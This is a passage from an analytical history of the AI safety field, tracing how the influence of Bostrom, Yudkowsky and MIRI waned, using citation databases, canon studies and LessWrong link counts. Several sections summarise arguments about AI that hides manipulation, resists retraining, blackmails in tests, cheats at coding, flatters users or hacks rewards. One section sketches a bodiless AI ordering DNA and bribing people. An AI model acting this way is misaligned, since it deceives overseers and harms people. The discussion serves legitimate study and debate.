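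Steinhardt thought the database favoured large organizations, particularly at the expense of PhD students. Riedel replied that it favoured safety organizations, small ones more than large, because the small ones tended to answer emails. Riedel and Deibel admitted that the database was unfair to unaffiliated researchers, whom they had no easy way to find. Their main test for including a paper was why it was written. They left out a paper if someone would probably have written it even without any concern about transformative AI, and Riedel thought this was true of Hendrycks's papers. Steinhardt answered that most papers from DeepMind and Berkeley's safety centre would fail the same test.

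The dispute then turned to MIRI. Steinhardt imagined a small group there that worked on verification, which means proving that a neural network will stay within certain limits, but failed to interest academics. He expected that the database would reliably include the group's papers. In reality, university researchers had found promising verification methods that many others were building on. This success had made verification look like ordinary machine learning, so the database left out the early papers. Steinhardt found this perverse because the real papers had achieved more than the imaginary ones.

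Riedel agreed that the cases should be treated alike, but would have left out the hypothetical MIRI papers too. Judging which papers had started something important required expertise that neither compiler had. For the time being, Riedel added the papers Steinhardt had named, but expected them to be removed in a later review.

Steinhardt found a general problem with measuring the founders' share of safety research. A bibliography that selects work by motive will include almost everything MIRI publishes, because MIRI explains how its work relates to advanced AI, but it will tend to drop other people's work once that work is successful enough to spread. This makes MIRI's share look larger than it would in a list that selected by content.

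By 2020 MIRI no longer published its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only works from that year in the database were papers that had first circulated as preprints several years earlier. One of them, "Cheating Death in Damascus", had been available since at least 2017. Some of the decline in MIRI's published output therefore reflects this policy rather than a loss of interest among its readers.

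### Which papers count as canonical now

Researchers who study the field from outside have to decide which works represent it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, wanted to know what alignment researchers mean by human values. They started from four papers that they considered canonical, relying on their own judgment and on citation counts above 1,000:

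- "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), by Christiano and colleagues;
- "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021), which proposes that language models should be helpful, honest and harmless;
- "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022), from Anthropic;
- "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022), from OpenAI.

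All four papers are about training systems on human judgments or turning language models into assistants, and three of them appeared after 2020. Smart and colleagues are critics of alignment research, so they had no reason to flatter the field when choosing them. Amodei and colleagues cited *Superintelligence* in 2016 to distinguish their work from the usual approach, while Smart and colleagues, ten years later, chose papers about training chatbots to represent it.

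Smart and colleagues gathered 576 papers published up to 2024 from the work that cites the four papers. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and two people read and scored each of the remaining 94. In 82 percent of these papers, people's preferences were used as a proxy for their values. In 87 percent, the technical method involved maximizing utility, the standard economic measure of how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences.

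These percentages are less informative than they look, because papers that cite work on learning from preferences will tend to use preferences. Smart and colleagues were also not surprised to find utility maximization, since it is built into the training method. If they had started from "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", *Superintelligence* and MIRI's agenda, they would have collected different papers and probably found a different theory of value. The choice of the four papers is better evidence about the canon than the results from the sample.

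In 91 percent of the papers, the researchers did not say whose values they wanted a system to follow. Yudkowsky had spent much of "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" on that question. In newer papers, researchers can skip it because their method works with whatever judgments the raters supply. In the OpenAI paper, the researchers acknowledged with unusual frankness that their model had learned mostly the preferences of its labellers and researchers, rather than broader human values. Most researchers in this part of the literature no longer address Yudkowsky's question or cite his text.

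*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, took a different approach. They tried to assemble what practitioners themselves regard as the canon, starting from landmark papers and adding others they found through social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers. They checked the result against four lists:

- the posts on AI safety that LessWrong's "Best Of" page collects;
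- the recommended materials of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI;
- Barak's Harvard syllabus;
- the references in a textbook by Hendrycks.

The outcome was 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

Here too, the date range excludes *Superintelligence* and the Sequences, regardless of their importance. The selection has other weaknesses. One commenter noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Another wrote that the students had taken a few communities' view of the canon as their standard, and should say so. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions, and that they had avoided keyword searches because they feared distorting the picture of a fragmented field with participants from many disciplines. They also agreed to compare their results with a larger, less selective set of papers.

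That commenter had suggested using citations as well. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone has about 5,000 citing papers, far more than any hand-made list could cover. The students had seriously considered this but decided against it. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and the students could not find a convincing formula to correct for age in a field where posts and preprints come out so quickly. It is also often unclear whether a citation means approval, whereas coauthors have at least publicly agreed to write a paper together. The students also cared more about who works with whom than about who influences whom.

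Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship for similar reasons. They call citations an imperfect signal of how readers receive a work and consider joint papers the most direct evidence that researchers engage with each other's agendas.

Co-authorship is a poor way to find the founders. The students connect each pair of co-authors on a paper with a line of weight 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors, so that papers with many authors do not overwhelm the network. Each line has a weight of 1 on a paper with two authors and 1/3 on a paper with ten. A paper with one author produces no lines. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences and his main papers alone, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* and "The Superintelligent Will" alone. Even if the network went back to 2001, these works would not connect their authors to anyone, however many people had read them.

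CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used citations to map research rather than rank it. Its *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* starts with clusters of papers linked by citations and looks for those with a substantial number of safety papers. This avoids the problem of comparing old and new citation totals. But CSET searched only for work on robustness, interpretability and learning from rewards, topics it took from three summaries of recent progress. The search would not identify research on agent foundations, even if the map contained a lot of it.

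### A history in 323 events

The founders' decline shows most sharply in a history of the field posted on LessWrong in 2026. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including foundings, publications, grants and public statements, and sorts them into 18 lines of research. One group of these lines, foundations and strategy, covers agent foundations, forecasting, attempts to have machines learn human values, and broad philosophical work on humanity's future. These are close to the topics MIRI and FHI worked on. The group's share of events fell from 67 percent in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while the share for technical safety rose to about 60 percent.

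Foundations and strategy accounted for six of the nine events in the first period (67 percent) and about five of the 82 events, excluding grants, in the last (6 percent). The number hardly changed, although the last period is much shorter than the first. The share fell because the log has many more events of other kinds in the last period.

The log's early events also leave out the writing that made the founders important, which is a serious gap for a history of what people read. Every event before 2013 is the founding of an organization. MIRI and FHI both appear under 2005, the year the compiler thinks MIRI turned to the risks of AI. The Sequences, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and "The Superintelligent Will" are not listed as events.

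The log's compiler says repeatedly that the counts reflect what the log collected rather than how much happened. Recent years are covered in much more detail because the compiler drew on live sources for them, while the early years had mostly retrospectives. The busiest year in the log is 2024, partly because it was the easiest to document.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the direction of the change is credible. Nearly all the early writing on AI risk was about foundations and strategy, so adding it would raise that group's starting share above 67 percent and make the fall steeper. Adding missing events from the past few years could raise or lower the final share, but bringing it close to its starting level would take dozens of new events in foundations and strategy and few elsewhere.

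The log helps distinguish two ways a line of research can disappear, though a chart of events by year would make both lines look inactive. The last event under reward modelling, the technique that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, is from that same year. Yet researchers published more and more about it under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it was absorbed into ordinary machine learning. Agent foundations lost the main organization behind it in 2024, when MIRI turned from technical research to communication and policy. That is its only late event in the log.

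Preprint searches have a similar weakness. Agent foundations barely appears in them before 2024, which the compiler attributes to the term being newer than the research. MIRI's early papers were about corrigibility, decision theory and similar problems, so a search for "agent foundations", the later name for the whole programme, can easily miss them.

### Why citations mislead

Scholarly databases count formal publications best, but much AI safety writing has never been formally published. In Riedel and Deibel's database, 161 of the 358 web items are posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Google Scholar does not collect citations for these posts, so Riedel and Deibel would have had to use comments and votes to find the notable ones. They left all web items out of their main analysis because they had collected them too haphazardly.

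Which organizations and formats are counted can affect whether technical research on AI safety appears to grow or shrink, as well as how individual works rank. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of technical safety papers from the 17 organizations fell by almost a third, from 73 to 50. Papers from all organizations fell less, from 92 to 82. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161. Posts are usually shorter than papers, so this rise does not prove that researchers did more work in 2020.

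Later databases have the same difficulty. *AI Safety Papers* includes blog posts because a lot of valuable writing goes straight to forums, and one user welcomed this because the posts contain much of what the alignment community knows. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* presents a newer database, whose maker was still looking for a good way to add forum posts.

Citation counts understate the influence of web essays, which affects Yudkowsky and also the writers who replaced him. "What failure looks like" and Cotra's essay on deep learning are web essays, as are large parts of the newer reading lists. Citation counts can make Christiano look far more influential than Yudkowsky because Christiano also wrote machine learning papers, which scholars routinely cite. Links between forum posts allow a fairer comparison of the two as essayists.

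An idea can also become so familiar that people stop citing its source, or cite a more recent one. Smart and colleagues describe a belief that motivates much alignment research, that AI systems might escape human control and do irreversible damage unless people align them with human values. They cite four works from 2019 to 2023, including a book by Stuart Russell and the early Anthropic paper on language assistants. None is by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or MIRI, although all three had made the argument years earlier.

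Roytburg and Miller credit the founders when they describe the same worry. They cite Bostrom for the claim that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, so people must work on alignment beforehand. They cite Yudkowsky for the claim that a superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction. In a tally of citations, these two papers would count as opposite evidence about the founders' influence, but they differ mainly in how far back they trace a common idea.

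Roytburg and Miller also use citations differently from earlier research, a difference that citation counts don't capture. Turner and colleagues relied on Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence to state what they were proving. Roytburg and Miller mention Bostrom and Yudkowsky in a brief history of safety research, but their analysis of 6,442 papers doesn't depend on either of them.

The sketch may even give the founders too much credit. It connects negative side effects with Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. The problems do resemble these ideas, but in 2016 Amodei and colleagues presented them as problems that researchers could study without such scenarios. If later writers credit the founders with that paper's agenda, the founders will be cited for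 work that was partly a reaction against them.

Citation counts for papers on human feedback overstate interest in AI safety, because people also cite these papers for unrelated reasons. The number of preprints that mention this kind of training or closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Someone who wants a chatbot to write shorter answers may cite Christiano and colleagues for the method without having thought about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who complains that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Whether or not that is fair to the researchers, many of their readers are developing products.

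The high citation count of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is strong evidence that its technique spread, but much weaker evidence that its view of safety replaced Bostrom's. Researchers had largely different reasons to cite the two works. The 2017 paper offers a training method that engineers could use, which *Superintelligence* does not, but it makes no general argument, as Bostrom does, that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

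Citations miss researchers' past experience as well as posts. Alexander Turner, who tried to prove a version of Bostrom's claim about power, is a core contributor to Google DeepMind's safety agenda, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Someone who has spent years working on an idea from 2012 brings that experience to later research, including the reasons for abandoning parts of the idea, whether or not the reference list mentions Bostrom.

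## How much weight do the founders still carry on LessWrong and in public?

LessWrong began with Yudkowsky's posts, so the founders are more likely to have kept their standing there than anywhere else. The site lists each post's pingbacks, its equivalent of citations, below the post.

One such list, under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* from November 2021, has 47 entries. Twenty are comments, and five posts appear twice because their writers also posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some people who linked to the discussion clearly disagreed with it, including the writer of "Why Yudkowsky is wrong about 'covalently bonded equivalents of biology'". A pingback means that someone thought readers should know about a text, whether or not that person agreed with it.

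### The most linked posts of 2022

In December 2023 a member of the LessWrong team published *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, hoping to find neglected posts for the site's annual review. Its spreadsheet covers 99 posts from 2022, by 44 authors, with a total of 2,479 pingbacks. Yudkowsky's three posts have 254 of these (10 percent), and the six by Soares, by then the head of MIRI, have 196 (8 percent). None of the posts is by Bostrom.

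Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" comes first, with 159 pingbacks. "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus on how to understand language models, has 128. Soares's post on the "sharp left turn", his name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not, has 97. Cotra's "Without specific countermeasures" has 84, and Yudkowsky's "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" has 74. The team also ranked the posts by the total karma, or net votes, of whatever linked to them, and Yudkowsky and Soares take the first three places on that measure.

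About a fifth of the pingbacks, 503 of them, come from the author of the post they point to. By the raw count, the most linked author is actually Steven Byrnes, with 259 links to 13 posts. Twelve of those posts are instalments of a series on AI that works like the brain, and Byrnes often linked from one instalment to another. David Gross, who wrote a series of "Notes on" various virtues, has three posts in the table with 69 pingbacks, all of them his own. Without self-links the total is 1,976, and the order of authors changes:

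| Author | Posts | All pingbacks | Pingbacks from others | Share of pingbacks from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 3 | 254 | 251 | 13% |
| John Wentworth | 9 | 224 | 203 | 10% |
| Nate Soares | 6 | 196 | 163 | 8% |
| janus | 2 | 161 | 153 | 8% |
| Alexander Turner | 5 | 140 | 109 | 6% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2 | 103 | 103 | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger | 4 | 112 | 84 | 4% |
| Paul Christiano | 4 | 81 | 79 | 4% |
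| Neel Nanda | 3 | 96 | 78 | 4% |
| Steven Byrnes | 13 | 259 | 64 | 3% |

Yudkowsky's lead holds up when self-links are removed, and becomes clearer. Other people linked to his three posts in the spreadsheet slightly more often than to the ten by five later essayists (Christiano, Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and Ngo), which received 228 such links. Yudkowsky's posts and one by MIRI's Rob Bensinger give the institute 22 percent of links from others, or 26 percent if Hubinger counts as MIRI. In the introductory course of late 2022, Bostrom and MIRI's staff had 12 percent of the core readings and Yudkowsky had none. By this rough comparison, the founders' circle had about twice as large a share on the forum as in the course.

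Yudkowsky was the most linked writer on the forum, but most of his links went to a single post, "AGI Ruin". Without it, his share of the remaining links from others would be 5 percent, about the same as Cotra's. The links were also spread across many writers. The effective number of authors was 17.8 when calculated from links, compared with 15.6 for the readings in the late 2022 course.

MIRI's kind of research also did better here than in courses. Wentworth's "Why Agent Foundations?" made the top ten, with 42 links from other people, the same year the introductory course cut agent foundations to about half an hour of reading.

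The spreadsheet covers only posts from 2022, so it measures how much attention the founders' new writing received but cannot rank the Sequences or MIRI's early papers. It probably also understates how much writers drew on older texts. One reader complained that year that most LessWrong posts do not cite related work, which made it hard to tell whether an idea was new or unknowingly reinvented. If writers seldom cite related work, their posts will contain few links to the ideas that everyone takes for granted.

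### Why people linked to "AGI Ruin"

"AGI Ruin", published in June 2022, is a numbered list of reasons Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He had sketched the central reason in the November 2021 discussion, with an example from arithmetic. Suppose developers train a young AI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then make it far more capable without further training. Yudkowsky predicts that the AI will work out that the answer is 4, because the reasoning that makes it good at everything else leads to that answer.

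He expects safety training to fail in the same way. Developers can catch a weak system manipulating people and train it to stop. A stronger system that plans by predicting consequences will find ways to manipulate people that nobody can detect, because manipulation helps with so many goals. The developers cannot mark the behaviour as bad and retrain the system, since the system may already have killed them. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence applied to a system that has been through safety training.

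An anonymous participant objected that a system useful enough to solve complex problems would already have needed deep corrections, and that faults in its goals would show up in earlier, simpler versions. Yudkowsky replied that a system with such faults also benefits from hiding what it is doing. They disagreed about how training works. If training gives a system a general understanding of what people want, that understanding should grow along with its other abilities. If training only suppresses particular outputs, Yudkowsky's arithmetic example is apt. In 2021 neither of them had an experiment that could settle this.

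*AGI Ruin* also describes how a machine without a body might act on the world. The machine could email DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribe or persuade someone to mix the contents of the parcels without knowing who the client is. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and expected a real one to think of something better.

Readers seem to have valued Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", about equally, giving them 870 and 862 karma. But other writers linked to "AGI Ruin" 157 times and to the reply only 28 times. They linked to Yudkowsky when they needed to cite the pessimistic case, including to argue against it.

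Yudkowsky's posts of that spring also changed what other people wrote about. In 2021 none of LessWrong's main topics accounted for more than 30 percent of its posts. From April 2022 the number of posts on AI rose sharply while the other topics stayed level, and much of the time the front page was almost entirely about AI. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), written by a member of the LessWrong team, partly attributes the surge to "AGI Ruin" and to "Death With Dignity", in which Yudkowsky announced that he did not expect humanity to survive. The impressive new systems PaLM and DALL-E 2 appeared at about the same time, and programmes that recruited alignment researchers were starting to produce graduates. Nobody can say how much each of these mattered. To the extent that Yudkowsky caused the surge, his own share of the forum's posts fell because he had persuaded other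 people to write there.

### Who has read the Sequences?

The same team worried that newcomers drawn by AI would never learn the habits of thought that LessWrong was set up to teach. Until then, anyone who wanted the background had to find the site's library and start on the Sequences, which run to about 400 posts. The team decided this was "a pretty big ask" and put together the Sequences Highlights, a short selection that a newcomer could read in a weekend.

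One user has calculated that the Sequences are 1.16 times as long as the King James Bible, which would make them about 914,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take roughly 60 hours, while the core readings of the November 2021 introductory course took a little over twelve hours.

The team member who explained the decision also considered the collection out of date in some sense, though they thought everyone who stayed in the alignment community should eventually read all of it. Yudkowsky had written against mistakes that people were making about twenty years earlier. More people now understood probabilistic reasoning, and they were making newer mistakes. A long-standing user was harsher and called the Sequences "tragically flawed". The user thought they were well written and taught readers to change their minds when the evidence changed, but relied on assumptions about the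 brain, and so about what AI would be like, that had aged badly once deep learning succeeded.

There is much less evidence on whether researchers have read the Sequences, and the most specific figure is a guess. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky described most alignment research as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", with exceptions for Christiano, Olah, Armstrong and a few people who had worked at MIRI. Later on the forum, one commenter complained that people working on alignment now tried much harder to justify their research than Yudkowsky and the old MIRI team ever had. Another replied that the Sequences were the justification. This commenter said that Yudkowsky had spent several years on them, more or less full time, and that ten years later many of the people asking him to explain himself had not read them.

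The first commenter had read them and remembered a defence of the claim that alignment is hard, but nothing specific about prosaic alignment. The second agreed that they do not criticise prosaic alignment directly, but thought they supply the outlook behind such criticism, and cited a passage where Yudkowsky warns against making clever plans to get round something one does not understand. Someone who has absorbed that lesson will be suspicious of a proposal to align a neural network without knowing what goes on inside it, while someone who has not may wonder why MIRI never wrote down its objections.

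The two then disagreed about how many people fell into each group. The first commenter had in mind people who posted on the Alignment Forum or worked at EleutherAI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Redwood, FHI (Bostrom's own institute) or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and expected most of them to have read the Sequences, the field's longest founding text. The second guessed, with low confidence, that at least a quarter of the people at these organizations had not, and probably more than half. Neither had counted. Both knew the field well but still had to guess, which suggests that by 2021 it was no longer a group of thirty people who all knew each other.

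Some readers still cite the Sequences in arguments. In April 2026, David Manheim replied on the Effective Altruism Forum to critics who wanted more empirical evidence for AI risk. He linked to a LessWrong page on "logical rudeness" and remarked that Yudkowsky had, unsurprisingly, anticipated the objection in the Sequences.

### A new book for the public

The critics in that discussion were answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They wrote it for people who had never heard of LessWrong, after MIRI had shifted most of its effort from research to warning the public. Its argument resembles that of "AGI Ruin". They argue that companies train an AI until it behaves well but do not choose the preferences that develop inside it. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted.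 In their view, a superintelligence with equally unpredictable preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them, and engineers have to solve the problem while the AI is still too weak to win, because they will not get a second attempt. The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and in the last chapters Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

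In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who agreed with about half of this, and had argued with Yudkowsky about the rest for years, set out the book's premises one by one. Yudkowsky and Soares defend three of them at length:

- a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to;
- it would almost certainly want something that destroys humanity as a side effect;
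- every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

The reviewer found two more claims that they assume with little argument. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that only answers questions and has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that there is no point in waiting for clearer warning signs.

The reviewer accepted the first premise easily and supported it with an argument from parenthood. Five-year-olds who plan to trap a parent and eat ice cream cannot succeed, because they do not know what they would need to think of. The reviewer was as uncertain after reading the book as before about whether developers could shape an AI's wants. The reviewer also called the book very important but not very good, and wished its authors had hired a better editor. Despite these doubts, the reviewer concluded that nobody should be building superintelligence.

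The reviewer compared the field's politics to the split between progressive and centrist Democrats. Many people whom Yudkowsky first convinced that AI was dangerous now study models, monitor them or audit the companies that build them. They regard his position as extreme and want to learn more before asking for drastic measures. Yudkowsky thinks they are playing at being sensible. If an aeroplane had a 50 percent chance of crashing, he would ground it before calling in the engineers.

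Other readers close to the field were also divided. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard recalled that the philosopher Will MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier had complained that the book differed too little from earlier versions of the argument and took too little account of a decade of deep learning. Tristan Katz found the overall argument fairly convincing but thought the book's version was not particularly strong. When Katz discussed it with friends, each of them found flaws and then repaired the argument with ideas from elsewhere.

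### Whom does a critic answer?

Mechanize aims to automate all valuable work in the economy, and its critics say that this will destroy the world. As Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) explain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the company's founders wanted to reply but found "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They chose to answer Yudkowsky's new book because he was the community's central figure and the book came closer than anything else to a canonical case.

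Erdil and Besiroglu were familiar with the subject, having worked at Epoch AI, a research group whose work Harvard's safety course assigns. Their description of the field fits the reading lists, where hardly any text appears in more than two or three programmes. But a critic can find an opponent without a shared text, as they did by choosing the field's best-known person.

Much of the essay by Barnett and colleagues is about evidence. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by chatbots, such as blackmail in a test, cheating at coding and flattering users, and they take these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss good behaviour as almost no evidence, on the grounds that companies train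 chatbots to seem friendly. The same reasoning could justify suspecting that a kind colleague secretly means harm.

The objection about good behaviour is the stronger of the two, and it rests on a principle Yudkowsky taught in the Sequences. If one result of a test would make a theory more likely, the opposite result must make it less likely. Suppose someone gives the theory of alien drives even odds, and thinks a model would misbehave in a certain test 40 percent of the time if the theory is true and 20 percent if it is false. Misbehaviour should raise their confidence in the theory to 67 percent, and good behaviour should lower it to 43 percent. If Yudkowsky and Soares replied that a weak model would behave much the same under either theory, their six examples would count for little as well.

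S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, went through the essay line by line and disputed that AI failures are humanlike. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online, which is hard to explain by ordinary human motives. S.K. also questioned how reassuring human drives would be, since keeping an AI that had them safe might be no easier than preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism. And no present model could take over the world or survive without people, so the fact that none has tried is little evidence of what a model that could would do.

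Barnett and colleagues also criticize the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, and upbringing often passes on values successfully. For example, people raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

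The forum user nonn replied that developers do not set those parameters one by one. They choose a simple score and an automatic rule for updating the network, which together would easily fit into DNA. The maze with red doors from "Risks from Learned Optimization" supports this reply, because being able to adjust every parameter does not help a developer who cannot see whether the agent is learning to seek doors or red things. Barnett and colleagues are right that training gives much finer control than evolution had, but developers can use that control only as well as they can tell right behaviour from wrong.

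Their last argument is that people make technology safe by building it, finding faults and fixing them. They see no sharp line between an AI too weak to resist and one strong enough to win. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can correct mistakes. S.K. answered with "AI 2027", in which a company improves its systems step by step and can no longer tell what their goals are once it cannot read their reasoning. The scenario doesn't prove that this will happen, but it does show that gradual progress is not enough by itself, because people also have to notice the faults while they can still act on them.

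### What a refutation would leave standing

In the forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Katz argued that even if Barnett and colleagues had completely refuted the book, they would not have answered the general case for worry. Critics can read several texts and respond to the best version of an argument, as academics normally do. Katz pointed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Robert Miles's videos, where the danger does not depend on alien preferences. In that argument, even a superintelligence with human motives would be disastrous if it pursued anything that left out part of what people collectively want.

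Bouchard, who admired the essay, thought it fair to treat a new and careful book as its authors' best statement, since a critic who substitutes a different argument is no longer discussing Yudkowsky and Soares. But Bouchard agreed that the community has several independent arguments, some of them incompatible with each other, and that refuting one book does not refute the community.

How much this matters depends on how independent the arguments are. If three independent arguments each had a 20 percent chance of being sound, there would be about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one was sound. Refuting one would lower that to 36 percent. If all three relied on the same doubtful premise, such as the claim that companies will build machines with long-term goals, disproving it would refute all three.

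Erdil counts the variety of arguments for fearing AI against the field, because it suggests to him that people started from the conclusion. Economists, by contrast, mostly give the same few reasons why tariffs do harm. The comparison is a little unfair, because economists have centuries of tariffs to study and nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, but it is still a reasonable warning against counting arguments without checking them.

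Much of the discussion under the essay strayed from evolution and evidence. People argued over whether Yudkowsky's salary at MIRI, or the fortune Mechanize might earn its founders, gave either side a reason to believe what it said. Yudkowsky defended his record of changing his mind. Bouchard regretted that so few comments dealt with the substance.

Near the end of their case against Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett and colleagues say the future risks they find most plausible are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. That view would have led them to the later essayists. Cotra's 2022 report and Christiano's account of a slow disaster both start from behaviour of that kind, and Christiano's needs neither alien drives nor a sudden jump in ability. Both arguments may be wrong, but the case against Yudkowsky and Soares does little to weaken them.

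## Why did the founding texts lose their central place?

In the summer of 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had recently explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. One reader asked whether the movement had examined such arguments carefully enough before making AI a priority. In their replies, people who had been involved for years disagreed about when opinion had changed.

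Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier, people around him thought the risk from AI was very high and expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly. Some wondered whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, since AGI might come before they finished. He thought that over the previous three years, people had come to expect more gradual progress and to worry about a wider range of dangers. He warned that he might be exaggerating in hindsight.

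Max Daniel, another participant, mostly did not recognize this picture. He had begun talking to researchers in mid-2016, when MIRI's view and Christiano's already coexisted and neither seemed dominant. By summer 2017, people including staff at key organizations were telling him that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". If people were already saying this, the change must have begun before Christiano's February 2018 essay arguing against a sudden takeoff, which Garfinkel thought had shifted many views. Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's safety agenda, said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's.

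All three were relying on memory, and nobody had taken a survey. Documents from the time support the earlier date, at least for researchers and funders. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to a post on why the institute's researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions. That summer Daniel Dewey, who ran technical safety research grants at Open Philanthropy, published his reservations about MIRI's central line of work. The two recollections may also be compatible. Garfinkel was describing the average view in a large community, and an opinion common among staff in 2017 could have taken years to reach everyone else.

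Whatever started the change must therefore have been at work by the first half of 2017, so the later events cited in several popular explanations cannot have started it.

### Doubts about MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then directed, had examined MIRI closely in 2016. MIRI chose five of its best recent papers and results, all on agent foundations. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics shared most of the reviewing. Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

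Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI add four to six researchers to its team of seven, but gave it $500,000 instead.

The advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were hardly neutral, since all four had co-written the rival agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", that same year. But Christiano had thought about these questions longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. MIRI had also predicted that, without much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research. They are still good evidence that its standing was low, since people with money to give and time to read the papers came away unconvinced.

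Dewey knew the founders' circle from his time as one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers. He spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. His 2017 post was about "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and decide. He agreed with MIRI that people might be unable to correct an advanced AI after a certain point, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that this research would prevent such mistakes.

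Dewey knew of no case in which such a complete theory had helped anyone find or fix a problem in a real AI system. Few AI researchers had taken up the work, although some had taken up other MIRI topics, such as corrigibility. He also thought it was more promising to train machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He gave MIRI's theory, considered alone, about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if researchers developed it fully. He lowered this to about 10 percent after allowing for the alternatives. He still wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size, because hardly anyone else would do the work if it turned out to matter.

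Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C language made a seemingly small decision about how to mark the end of a piece of text, and it was still causing security holes decades later. He thought basic theory could help the designers of advanced AI avoid similar small, early mistakes. The example shows that such mistakes can do lasting damage, but not that MIRI's theory would have caught them.

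These doubts fit the date better than any other explanation, but they concern only some of the founding texts. Dewey and his colleagues accepted that advanced AI might be catastrophic. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. Someone could share all of Dewey's doubts about agent foundations and still tell every newcomer to read *Superintelligence*.

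### Doubts about the argument itself

Garfinkel went further by criticising the case that Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays made for worrying about AI. He did so in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for 80,000 Hours.

His first objection was to the "brain in a box", the interview's name for a sudden leap by a single system, which Christiano also doubted. If progress is fairly smooth, the first AI that could do everything a person can would appear among many other very capable systems, and people would already have had a chance to learn from smaller failures.

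He also thought the classic thought experiments gave too much weight to how hard it is to write down human preferences. Machines learn to recognize faces even though nobody can write down exactly what a face looks like, and they might learn what people want in the same way.

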